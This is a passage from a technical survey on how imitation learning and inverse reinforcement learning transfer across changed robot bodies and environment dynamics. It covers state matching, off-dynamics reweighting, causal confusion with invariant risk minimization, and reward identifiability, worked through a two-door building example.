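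These three methods weaken the objection that copying needs demonstrations from every body. But they also need a geometric model of the new robot, which the demonstrations didn't provide, much as an agent that re-optimizes a reward needs a model of its new environment. A geometric model of a robot is usually much easier to get than a model of how objects slide, bend or break, because robots normally come with a description of their own geometry. EmbodiSteer also needs the positions of the obstacles. It avoids collisions through a constraint that its designers wrote, so in that respect the robot is planning toward a stated objective.

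The results support the claim that copying can work on a new body. They don't show whether it works better than inferring a reward, because none of the three teams compared its method with a robot that learns a reward from the same demonstrations, although other researchers use learned rewards to transfer behavior between bodies.

### New places, objects and starting positions

Another objection is that copied policies still get much worse outside the conditions in their data. π0.5 at first tidied the spice rack in a test kitchen only 32% of the time, despite its varied pretraining and robot demonstrations from many other homes. Three hours of human recordings of that task in the same kitchen raised this to 71%. This suggests that variety reduced the data needed for a new place but did not eliminate the need for it.

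Changing the starting position causes similar trouble. In KITE's bin-placing test, a five-fingered hand succeeded 85% of the time from its usual starting pose. Wang and colleagues then moved the hand and replayed the same intended contacts from the demonstrations, so that only the conversion into joint angles could fail. The success rate fell to 80% after a change of 5 cm and 30°, 66% after a 180° flip and 57% after a 30 cm shift.

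Advocates of copying can reply that these are gaps in the data. KITE's conversion network trained on starting poses that typically differed from the target pose by only about 5 mm and 5° at the base, so a 30 cm shift was far outside its training data. EmbodiSteer found direct evidence that coverage helps. In a simulated coffee-making task, increasing the number of demonstrations from 20 to 200, or varying the demonstrated paths more, made the policy succeed more often when steering pushed it off its intended course. This reply works for any condition that someone can anticipate and demonstrate. It is less helpful for rare or dangerous conditions, where a correct inferred reward would be most useful.

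### When copying people makes a robot worse

Adding human data can also make a policy worse, because people move in ways that robots can't, and a policy that learns to predict human actions may try to reproduce them. In *EGOWAM*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to place a cup on a saucer, fold a T-shirt and load a grocery bag. They used 300 to 360 robot demonstrations per task and added either an equal number of human recordings or about ten times as many. With behavioral cloning, adding human data made the robot worse at the cup and T-shirt tasks than training on robot data alone, and helped only with the groceries. People tended to hold the cup sideways, while the gripper had to grasp it from the front, and the policy produced humanlike motions that the robot couldn't carry out.

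To test this explanation, Li and colleagues reversed which task had human motions that closely matched what the robot could do. When people loaded groceries with unusual grasps and large head movements, adding their data lowered the cloned policy below the robot-only level on that task too. When a demonstrator copied the robot's viewpoint and grasp on the cup task, human data raised the cloned policy above the robot-only level.

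Their remedy is a world-action model. The policy has one shared network with two outputs, one for the next actions and one for the future state of the scene, and training minimizes the sum of the two errors:

total loss = action loss + λ × scene-prediction loss

where λ sets the weight of the second term (1 in their experiments). A human hand and a gripper may hold a cup differently, but in both cases the cup ends up on the saucer. Predicting the scene can therefore train the shared network on what people achieve even where their movements are useless to the robot. The scene output is dropped once training ends, so the robot doesn't plan with it, and no reward is involved. It is still copying, with a different training target.

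The choice of what to predict made a large difference. Predicting the future image gave weak transfer, because an image also records what the hand looks like and how the camera moved. Predicting features from DINO, an image network whose output reflects what objects are more than their exact appearance, worked better and improved performance with new objects and scenes by up to a factor of four. Predicting how points in the scene move in three dimensions, after removing the camera's own movement, also worked better than predicting the image. It gave the best results in familiar conditions, an improvement of 20% to 30%, and beat robot-only training even when the human motions didn't match the robot's.

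The result for images may help explain a finding in EgoStudy, where the world-action model also predicted future video. With additional human data, it improved less than the VLA at predicting wrist movements, and its representations of human and robot scenes didn't become more similar.

Defenders of plain action prediction can also reply that Li and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task on a few hundred robot demonstrations. Kareer and colleagues likewise found that human data didn't help, and possibly hurt, until their model had more varied pretraining. However, their data collectors were told to repeat each task in separate episodes, as robot operators do, and to keep their hands in view, so the recordings may have matched the robot better than everyday human behavior would. Neither team trained a widely pretrained VLA on deliberately mismatched recordings, which would test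 whether pretraining solves the problem or careful recording avoids it.

Scene prediction hasn't produced new kinds of movement so far. Li and colleagues report that a robot that can fold T-shirts still can't learn to fold shorts from human recordings. The egg-sorting robot also started with a related skill, since its own demonstrations had taught it to pick up an egg and put it in a carton.

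## Copying that corrects for changed dynamics

People and grippers hold a cup differently, but both can put it on the saucer. Research older than the large robot policies applies the same idea to changed dynamics. The learner imitates the states the demonstrator reached and finds its own actions for reaching them.

The learner needs its own actions because the dynamics determine what an action leads to. The same push on a joint moves a heavy leg less than a light one. Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, give the example of a slow robot that learns to cross a maze from a fast one. The slow robot can't carry out the fast one's movements, but the path is still useful to it.

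### Following the demonstrator's states

Many of these methods descend from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016. GAIL trains two networks against each other. One, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. The other is the learner's policy, which trains by reinforcement learning and earns more reward the more its pairs resemble the demonstrator's. Under new dynamics the demonstrator's actions lead somewhere else, so state-only versions show the discriminator just the state s, or the transition from s to the next state s′. The learner then looks for the policy π that minimizes

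distance(ρ_π under the new dynamics, ρ_E under the old dynamics)

where ρ(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s, and E is the demonstrator. To do this it has to practice in the new environment or a simulator, just as an agent that re-optimizes a reward does.

Liu and colleagues add a more local form of guidance. One network learns from the demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's next state. An inverse dynamics model, trained on the learner's own movements, infers the action that would take the learner there. Reinforcement learning improves this initial policy, with a reward for visiting the demonstrator's states and a penalty for straying far from the inverse model's actions. The local guidance matters because the reward for visiting states depends little on their order. For example, a learner that runs ten slow strides passes through much the same states as an expert that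 runs a hundred fast ones.

Tests of the method used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The demonstrations came from the standard body, and the learners had different bodies. Scores are total reward, and an expert on the standard body earns about 6,200.

| Learner's body | Behavioral cloning | GAIL | State alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the density, with stronger joint gearing | 551 | −1,089 | 5,608 |
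| Two front legs at three-quarters length | 1,042 | −1,034 | 3,306 |
| One-tenth the density | 4,937 | −972 | 4,335 |

State alignment did far better than cloning on the first two bodies, where cloned actions led the robot into dangerous states, but cloning did better on the light body. Liu and colleagues say their method led in all six tests, but by their exact scores, adversarial IRL also did slightly better than state alignment on a heavy swimming robot.

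A learner may be unable to reproduce the demonstrator's states exactly, which makes them a poor direct target. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, have the learner imitate its own best attempts instead. Their indirect method rests on an inequality:

average of f over the demonstrator's data ≥ average of f over the stand-in's data − L × W

Here f is a learned score for state-action pairs, L limits how sharply f can change, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn one set of data into the other. The stand-in is a small buffer of the learner's own runs. Training repeats three steps:

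1. The learner tries the task in its own environment.
2. A critic network scores each run by how close its states are to the demonstrator's, and the buffer keeps the best five.
3. The learner trains to imitate the buffer, including its actions.

The buffer contains only behavior the learner has already produced, so the learner can do all of it. The demonstrator's actions aren't needed because the critic compares only states.

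Gangwani and Peng gave each learner a single demonstration of 1,000 states and then changed the simulator. With gravity halved, their indirect method scored 4,155 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, while a version of GAIL that matches transitions scored 1,518. Under normal gravity the two had scored 5,240 and 5,082. On Ant, their method also beat GAIL in low gravity, 1,617 to 594, but that was only about half of the 3,320 it scored under normal gravity. In these tests, copying states reduced the drop in performance, but much of the drop remained.

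### State matching at the locked door

In the building with two doors, the demonstrator visits states S, A and G. If the left door is then locked, the learner can't enter A. Whether it still reaches G depends on what it is trying to match.

Suppose the learner gets 1 for entering G and −p for entering any room the demonstrator never visited. Going right earns −p for B, −0.9p for C and 0.81 for G, a total of 0.81 − 1.9p. Waiting at S forever earns 0. Neither option earns credit for A, so the learner goes right if p is below about 0.43 and otherwise stays at S. A penalty for staying at S, where the demonstrator spent only one step, would favor leaving.

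A learner that matches transitions is worse off. The demonstrator went from S to A and from A to G, and neither transition is possible any more. The learner gets no credit for reaching the goal G from C, because the demonstrator never made that transition.

Another option is to aim for the closest state the learner can reach. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) trains an intermediary policy, the "advisor", to propose such states. But if closeness is straight-line distance, S may be closer to A than B is, and the learner stays at the door. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) measures distance in a learned space that is supposed to reflect the environment's dynamics. In a test where the expert HalfCheetah had a torso half as long as the learner's, this method outperformed several earlier ones. Its distance would help at the door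 if it counted S as far from G once the short route had closed.

Like IRL, state matching learns a score and then trains a policy on it in the new environment. However, a state-matching score is high wherever the demonstrator went, including rooms that were only on the way to the goal.

### Reweighting experience from the old environment

Practice in the new environment can be expensive or dangerous. Off-dynamics methods do most of their training in a source environment, such as a simulator, and correct for the ways it differs from the target environment where the policy will run. A method from 2020 called DARC adds a term to the reward for each transition:

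modified reward = r + log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a)

The added term is negative when a result is less likely in the target than in the source. Two classifiers estimate it by predicting which environment a transition came from. One takes the result s′ as input and the other does not. If the source is the open building and the target is the locked one, going left from S to A has probability 1 in the source and 0 in the target. The penalty is infinite, so the learner goes right even in the source, where the left door is open.

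This works because the right-hand route is the same in both buildings. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* that DARC does much worse when the best behavior has different results in the two environments. On HalfCheetah, a DARC policy scored 4,897 in the source but only 653 in the target, where gravity was 1.5 times normal. The policy followed a path that was reasonable for the target, using actions suited to the source.

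Their method, DARAIL, treats the DARC policy's runs in the source as demonstrations and trains a second policy to produce the same state transitions in the target. Most of the practice still happens in the source. The learner takes one step in the target for every hundred in the source, and weights each source transition by ρ = p_target / p_source. The reward for the second policy is

−log D + ρ × (r + log D)

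where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the learner, and r is the true reward. If the two environments agree on a transition, ρ is 1, the log terms cancel and only r remains. If the transition is almost impossible in the target, ρ is near 0 and the learner relies on its resemblance to the demonstration. The scores below are for the target with 1.5 times normal gravity.

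| Simulated robot | DARC policy | DARAIL without the true reward | DARAIL | Optimal in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 653 | 2,666 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| Ant | 1,587 | 990 | 3,472 | 5,320 |
| Walker2d | 257 | 525 | 4,409 | 4,254 |
| Reacher | −55.3 | −16.5 | −9.5 | −8.3 |

DARAIL's score on Walker2d is above the supposed optimum, but the gap is within the spread between runs. The comparison between the second and third columns is more important. Imitation with reweighting alone recovered little on Walker2d and did worse than the unmodified DARC policy on Ant. Much of DARAIL's success therefore depends on knowing the true reward, which a learner with only human demonstrations doesn't have. The demonstrations in these tests also came from a policy trained on that same reward, not from people.

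Guo and colleagues prove a bound on DARAIL's loss that assumes ρ never exceeds some limit. A locked door breaks this assumption. Pushing it leaves the agent at S, an outcome with probability 0 in the open building, so the denominator of ρ is zero.

### Finding which states correspond

State matching requires the demonstrator and the learner to share at least part of a state space. Liu and colleagues trained an Ant to cross a maze using demonstrations from a point that could slide around. They set the learner to match the first two numbers of its state, which gave its position in the maze. After a million training steps, the Ant reached the other side 80% of the time. A person and a robot hand have no such obvious shared coordinates, so some methods try to learn how their states correspond.

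Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, learn two maps. The map f turns a learner's state into the corresponding demonstrator's state, and g turns a demonstrator's action into a learner's action. The learner acts by combining them with the demonstrator's policy π_E:

learner's action = g(π_E(f(learner's state)))

If the learner's building were a mirror image of the demonstrator's, f would match each room with its reflection and g would swap left and right. The training objective rewards the combined policy for doing well and penalizes it when its transitions, translated into the demonstrator's terms, look unlike the demonstrator's own:

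minimize −performance + λ × distance(translated transitions, demonstrator's transitions)

To learn the maps, the method needs demonstrations of several other tasks by both bodies, but these don't have to be synchronized. More tasks help because each one rules out some false correspondences. If an adult and a robot have only demonstrated waving, nothing determines how their legs correspond. Once it has the maps, the learner can perform a new task without further practice. Kim and colleagues prove that this gives an optimal policy if the two problems share enough structure. A robot can imitate a person who has more joints if the task needs only the joints they share. If the task needs a joint the robot lacks, no correct map exists.

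Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, do without the other tasks. They compare distances within each body's behavior and never measure a distance between the two bodies. If the demonstrator's first and last states are far apart, the learner's should be too. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance formalizes this:

GW² = minimum over u of Σ |d_E(x, x′) − d_L(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′)

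where x and x′ are two of the demonstrator's state-action pairs, y and y′ are two of the learner's, d_E and d_L measure distance within each domain, and u says how strongly each x corresponds to each y. The learner receives a reward for making this number small. It can learn from a single demonstration, but the result is optimal only up to a transformation that preserves distances, such as a reflection. Fickinger and colleagues rerun the method from different random starts to find a policy that is actually optimal, which takes some way of recognizing one.

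The building example shows how this method can fail. The demonstrator's states S, A and G are 1, 1 and 2 steps apart, and so are S, B and C in the locked building. A learner that compared only these distances would match the demonstration perfectly by stopping in C, one step short of the goal. The optimality theorem doesn't cover this case, because the two buildings no longer have the same structure. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a variant that uses known pairs of corresponding points. Telling the learner that G in one building is G in the other would prevent this mistake, but someone has to know which points matter.

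### Stopping when the situation is unfamiliar

A copying agent could recognize that its demonstrations no longer apply and stop, instead of correcting its actions. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, work out when this is possible for any change in dynamics. The learner gets recordings of an expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only of the same expert's states in the test environment. For example, a car maker might have full records from its own fleet but only dashcam video from a new city.

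Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts from a fixed class of candidate policies:

1. Keep every candidate that agrees with all the recorded actions.
2. Choose one of these as the base policy, which will act.
3. Use the state-only recordings to pick a small set of other surviving candidates, the validators, that tend to expose the points where the survivors disagree.
4. Run the base policy while every validator agrees with its next action, and stop at the first disagreement.

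The guarantee is that the learner rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the test environment, its cost up to the stopping point is little more than the expert's over the same stretch. For deterministic policies, both the stopping rate and the excess cost shrink roughly in proportion to √(log N / n), where N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recordings from each environment. Halving them therefore takes about four times as many recordings. If the expert's choices are partly random, the proven rate is much slower, and halving the error can take 32 times as many labeled recordings.

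Suppose the agent in the building can see the lamp that shows whether the door is locked. The lamp is off in all the training recordings, so the surviving candidates all go left when it is off but may do anything when it is on. When the lamp is on, if a validator would go right and the base policy would go left, the agent stops at S. It gets no reward, just like the clone that pushes the door forever. Stopping is better than taking a wrong action only where the wrong action does harm.

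Without the lamp, every surviving candidate goes left at S, no validator rejects them, and the agent pushes the door. The guarantee assumes that the expert follows the same rule from state to action in both environments, but here the expert's choice at S has changed. Goel and colleagues extend their results to experts whose behavior differs between the two, but the error grows with the difference, and the bound is uninformative in this case.

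A learner that stops leaves its task unfinished, and the main guarantee doesn't limit how often this happens in the test environment. A policy that always stopped there would satisfy the second part of the guarantee. Goel and colleagues can bound how often the learner stops there only if the change in dynamics is limited. The basic performance measure also covers only the time before the learner stops, so it leaves out what happens afterward, for example to a car that halts in a fast lane. Goel and colleagues therefore analyze a second version, in which the expert takes over and the measure covers the whole run.

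They tried the second version on a simulated moon lander, with 30 recordings from calm conditions and 30 state-only recordings with wind and a stronger initial push. As they let the learner tolerate more disagreement, handovers soon fell to almost none in calm conditions but declined much more slowly in wind. As handovers became rarer, performance in wind worsened toward that of an ordinary clone. The experiment chose validators in a simpler way than the proofs do, so it is better evidence for the idea than for the guarantee.

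### When the demonstrator's states are the wrong target

Copying a demonstrator's states fails when the learner can't reach them. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) warns that directly imitating demonstrations with unreachable states can lead to poor results of unknown kinds, and later work mostly tries to filter these demonstrations out. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a method by Cao and Sadigh in which an inverse dynamics model outputs "None" for a transition the learner can't make. Accurate models of this kind are hard to learn. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labels a transition infeasible when the learner's estimate of the action behind it has a large error, but acknowledges that a large error doesn't prove the transition impossible. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware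 Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) uses the learner's own experience to give infeasible transitions less influence.

Filtering demonstrations after they are collected can leave few usable ones. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) therefore also gives the demonstrator feedback on feasibility, so they can show the robot something it can do. Where possible, this is probably the most reliable remedy, but it requires the demonstrator to be present after the robot's limits are known.

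A filter also doesn't replace what it removes. In the locked building, it would discard the step from S to A and keep the step from A to G, which the learner can never use.

States that the learner can reach but shouldn't are a harder problem. Suppose the demonstrations come from the locked building and the learner acts in the open one. It can copy the demonstrator's path through S, B, C and G perfectly, but it has a regret of 0.09 because the left route is now shorter. The loss is larger if someone locks the door between A and G instead. With a score of 1 each for entering A and G, a state-matching learner goes left for the immediate credit, gets stuck in A and has a regret of 0.81. Guo and colleagues also object that the demonstrations used by earlier imitation methods may not be optimal in the target environment. A feasibility filter discards nothing in the open building, because the learner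 can make every step it is copying. With the door between A and G locked, the filter would discard the step from A to G but keep the step from S to A, so the learner could still walk into the dead end. A filter would also keep a driver's dry-road speeds on an icy road, because the car can still reach them.

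## Copying only what stays the same across environments

Some researchers attribute the failure of copied policies more to the policies' inputs than to the change in environment. In their view, the demonstrator's rule often still holds in the new environment, but the copied policy instead learned to respond to cues that happened to accompany the demonstrator's actions. They propose collecting demonstrations in several environments, finding the cues whose link with the actions is the same in all of them, and copying using only those cues.

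### Braking because the light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Braking lasts for many frames, so when the light is on in one frame, the driver is usually braking in the next, and A learns to brake when the light is on. Both networks predict the recorded actions well, but only B drives well. When a pedestrian steps out in front of A, the light is off because A isn't already braking, so A doesn't start to brake.

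De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the policy treats something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's actions as their cause. A telltale sign is that extra information makes imitation worse. They showed this in five simulated tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. Clones with this input needed many more demonstrations to match clones without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the clones with the added input predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when they played.

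The same pattern appeared in another team's earlier driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Testing a clone on held-out recordings can't reveal the problem, because the accidental cue works there too.

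Robots have similar trouble. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies relied too heavily on the robot's readings of its own position and so memorized the demonstrated paths. On robots with wide-angle wrist cameras, removing that input raised average success from 0% to 85% when the height of the setup changed and from 6% to 64% when the setup moved sideways.

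Recordings from one environment may not be enough to separate the causes of a demonstrator's choices from inputs that only correlate with them. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard statistical test on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Once the test accounted for the previous state and action, every input, including the true causes, looked almost unrelated to the demonstrator's choice. They therefore trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by querying the demonstrator or by running the policies and comparing their total rewards. With the second approach, after tens of runs, the policies for MountainCar and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) performed nearly as well as a clone that was not misled by irrelevant inputs.

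GAIL also avoided the confusion on Hopper, though it took about 1,500 runs. It probably succeeded because it practices in the environment, where acting on a false cue soon leads to states the expert never visited. A learner that can neither practice nor query the expert needs other evidence to tell which cues are false.

### Comparing environments

Demonstrations from several environments can supply it. If a cue causes the demonstrator's action, the action should depend on it in the same way everywhere, while an accidental link is likely to vary. The invariance principle turns this into a search for a representation Φ of the observation x such that

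p(a | Φ(x)) is the same in every training environment

where p(a | Φ(x)) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a, given what the representation keeps.

Suppose a driver brakes in 75% of the frames that show a pedestrian and in 25% of the others, and pedestrians appear in half of all frames. The recordings come from two cars whose dashboard lights are usually, but not always, on when the driver brakes. In a third car, the light is usually on when the brakes are off. The table shows how often each cue matches the driver's action.

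| Cue | Car 1 (training) | Car 2 (training) | Car 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Dashboard light | 90% | 80% | 10% |

If the two cues are related only through the driver's action, a clone trained on the pooled recordings can use both, but it follows the light whenever they disagree because the light is the stronger cue. It matches the driver 85% of the time in the training cars and 10% in the third. A policy that uses only the pedestrian matches the driver 75% of the time in all three. The training cars already show that the light's link to braking varies, since a lit dashboard means a 90% chance of braking in car 1 and 80% in car 2, while a pedestrian means a 75% chance in both.

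Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name, builds this comparison into training. Its practical version is

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the prediction, and R_e(Φ) is its average error in environment e. Minimizing only the sum of these errors would be ordinary pooled training. The number w rescales the prediction. If the slope of the error at w = 1 isn't zero, a different scale would lower the error in environment e, so the same prediction doesn't suit every environment. The weight λ sets how much this mismatch counts relative to the error.

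Suppose the example codes braking as +1 and not braking as −1, codes both cues the same way, and uses squared error. The best pooled prediction from the light alone is 0.7 × light. Its errors in the two training cars are 0.37 and 0.65, and its slopes are −0.14 and +0.14, so the penalty is about 0.04 × λ. The best prediction from the pedestrian alone is 0.5 × pedestrian, with an error of 0.75 and a slope of exactly zero in each car. The total error is 1.02 for the light and 1.50 for the pedestrian, so the light has the lower sum of error and penalty until λ reaches about 12. A prediction that mixes the cues keeps some weight on the light at any finite λ, but less and less as λ grows, approaching zero.

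Arjovsky and colleagues ran almost the same experiment with images of handwritten digits, where the digit corresponded to the pedestrian and its color to the light. When the color cue reversed, accuracy was 17.1% with pooled training, 66.9% with IRM, and 73.0% for a model that saw only grayscale images.

### An imitation method built on the principle

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, adapt the idea to a learner that has only recordings. Their method, ICIL, divides each observation into a part s that causes the demonstrator's actions and a noise part η that doesn't. It assumes that:

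- the demonstrator's actions depend only on s, by the same rule in every environment;
- s occurs with the same frequencies and changes in the same way everywhere, so only the noise has different dynamics;
- the training environments differ in their noise and not in the causes of the actions;
- the observations include everything that affects the demonstrator's choice.

One network extracts s from observations in all the environments, and a separate network for each environment extracts η. Training minimizes the sum of five losses:

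1. *Invariance.* A classifier tries to tell from s which environment an observation came from, and the network that extracts s learns to leave it guessing.
2. *Dynamics.* Together, s, η and the action must predict the next observation, so the two parts can't discard what matters for what happens next.
3. *Independence.* This loss penalizes any information that s and η share.
4. *Policy.* The policy predicts the demonstrator's action from s alone, as in behavioral cloning.
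5. *Energy.* A separate model learns to give low scores, or "energy", to observations like the demonstrator's. The policy must choose actions whose predicted next observation has low energy, which discourages it from drifting off the demonstrated path.

In three simulated control tasks, Bica and colleagues added copies of some state variables to the input. They multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by random numbers between −1 and 1 in the test environment. For a fourth task, the video game BeamRider, they rotated the training images 10° to the left or right and tested on upright ones. ICIL consistently beat the other methods with 1 to 20 demonstrations per training environment. Adding the IRM penalty to the other methods generally didn't help and made training less stable. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, removing the invariance loss hurt ICIL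 more than removing any other loss.

The healthcare test used intensive care records, and the action was whether to put a patient on a ventilator. Bica and colleagues added 20 false cues that matched the doctor's action with probability 0.1 in one training set, 0.2 in the other, and 0.8 in the test set.

| Method | Accuracy in the held-out environment | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 78.3% | 0.762 |
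| Behavioral cloning with IRM | 79.1% | 0.767 |
| ICIL | 85.5% | 0.856 |

ICIL made about a third fewer errors than cloning, but the scores measure agreement with doctors, because nobody can replay the patients' treatment. The researchers also added the false cues themselves, so the tests show that ICIL can remove cues that fit its assumptions, but not how often accidental cues in real hospitals fit them.

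The invariance loss also departs from the principle by making s equally common across environments, whereas the principle requires only that the action depend on s in the same way. Suppose car 1 drives in a city and car 2 in the countryside. The classifier could tell them apart by how often pedestrians appear, so the loss would push the network to hide the pedestrians. For this reason, Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance.

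### Too few environments, and a strong baseline

If the light had matched the driver's action 90% of the time in both training cars, comparing the cars could not have shown that the light was misleading. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments IRM needs when the observations are a linear mixture of stable and unstable features. IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than unstable features. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses only unstable features has lower training error than the invariant one. Two cars are enough for one misleading light, but a camera image may contain thousands of misleading features and so require thousands of environments.

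Their result for nonlinear models is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training data. In environments that differ enough from the training environments, it behaves like a pooled model, and its accuracy is close to zero if the unstable correlations reverse. This proves that such a predictor can nearly minimize the objective, but not that training will always find it.

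Experiments have also been discouraging. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Carefully tuned pooled training did as well as the specialized methods or better. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports 85.5% for pooled training, 83.5% for IRM and 86.2% for the best of the classic alternatives it lists. IRM's success with colored digits also proved fragile. In the standardized comparison reported in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), IRM scored 21.5% when the color cue reversed, compared with 21.1% for pooled training.

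One likely reason is the choice of λ. Someone who tunes the driving policy on held-out frames from cars 1 and 2 will find that the light gives 85% accuracy and the pedestrian 75%, and will set λ too low. Training on one car and validating on the other doesn't help, because the light still scores at least 80%. Only data from a car like the third would favor the pedestrian, and using it would mean tuning on the test data. Setting λ very high is also risky. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that accuracy on PACS rose with moderate pressure toward invariance, then collapsed under strong pressure, which removed useful information too.

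Defenders can reply that most of these benchmarks hardly test the problem. In all seven datasets except the colored digits, the style of the images changes but the rule linking an image to its label probably doesn't, so pooled training leaves little to correct. Imitation differs because a policy's actions affect what it sees next, which creates cues like the brake light. But adding IRM to imitation methods didn't help in the ICIL experiments, which weakens this reply.

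### Finding the cues in robot data

Recent robotics research mostly looks for particular shortcuts instead of enforcing invariance in general. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds that policies trained on large mixed datasets, including Open X-Embodiment, rely on shortcuts, but it doesn't identify which ones. Pooling many sources therefore doesn't guarantee that accidental cues cancel out, which complicates the case for copying from very diverse data.

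When researchers can identify the cue, the remedy can be simple. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background went with horizontal pulling. When the background was white, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which made the top book fall, and it succeeded 44% of the time. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations that caused the failures, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%.

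Other methods change what the policy attends to. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to guide a cloned policy toward the relevant parts of an image. *CofactVLA* (2026) suppresses visual shortcuts in a VLA, and in one example it completed a task on a checkered background where π0.5 failed. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) learns which image features a policy should use and reports better results than randomizing the training scenes. It can't check every subset of features because its image encoding has 153,600 numbers.

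### When the demonstrator's own behavior changes

These methods all look for a rule that the demonstrator follows everywhere. In the building with two doors, the demonstrator goes left at S when the left door is open and right when it is locked. If the learner sees only its location, no representation gives the same action probabilities in both buildings, so these methods have nothing invariant to copy. A clone trained on the pooled demonstrations still reaches the goal eventually.

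If the learner also sees the lamp, going left when it is off and right when it is on is an invariant rule. This rule satisfies the invariance principle because each lamp setting occurs in only one building, so nothing contradicts it. ICIL would have trouble learning the rule, however, because the lamp identifies the building perfectly. The invariance loss would push the network to discard the one cue that explains the demonstrator's choice. This case violates ICIL's assumption that the causes of the actions don't differ between environments.

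A driver who brakes earlier on ice poses the same problem if the policy's inputs don't show the ice. The distance to the car ahead does cause braking, but the relationship differs between dry and icy roads, so an invariance method may discard distance as an input. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) studies prediction when the rule linking inputs to outputs varies, and gives conditions under which extra information about the new environment, such as unlabeled examples, should help. A demonstrator who goes left in one building and right in the other gives useful evidence to a learner that infers rewards, because fewer rewards explain both choices than explain either alone.

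## Whether behavior reveals enough of the reward to transfer

An inferred reward can only transfer if the demonstrations contain enough information to recover it. Demonstrations *identify* a reward if, in principle, they single it out from all the alternatives. Economists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change how they make decisions when a government changes its policies. A model that only fits past behavior can't predict the effect of a new policy, because that effect depends on what people want.

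### Rewards that explain the same behavior

Reward shaping adds a term to a reward without changing which behavior is best:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. An agent gains Φ(s′) when it enters state s′ and loses the same amount when it leaves, so the added terms cancel along any path except for the potential of the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

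Designers use shaping to speed up learning, for example by rewarding an agent for getting closer to its goal. Shaping is a problem for a learner that infers rewards, because it can't tell the true reward from its shaped versions using an optimal agent's demonstrations, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

In the building with two doors, suppose Φ is the value of each room, which is 0.9 for S and B, 1 for A and C, and 0 for G, where the run ends. The shaped reward is then the *advantage function*, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one.

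| Action | True reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Go left at S | 0 | 0 |
| Go right at S | 0 | −0.09 |
| Wait at S or B | 0 | −0.09 |
| Go on from B | 0 | 0 |
| Go on from A or C | 1 | 0 |
| Wait in A or C | 0 | −0.1 |

The advantage explains the demonstrator's behavior perfectly. Going left returns 0, going right returns −0.09, and waiting forever returns −0.9, each 0.9 less than under the true reward. But if someone locks the left door and the agent re-optimizes the advantage, pushing left still returns 0 and going right still returns −0.09, so the agent pushes left forever. It behaves exactly like the copied policy and gets no true reward, although going right would get it 0.81.

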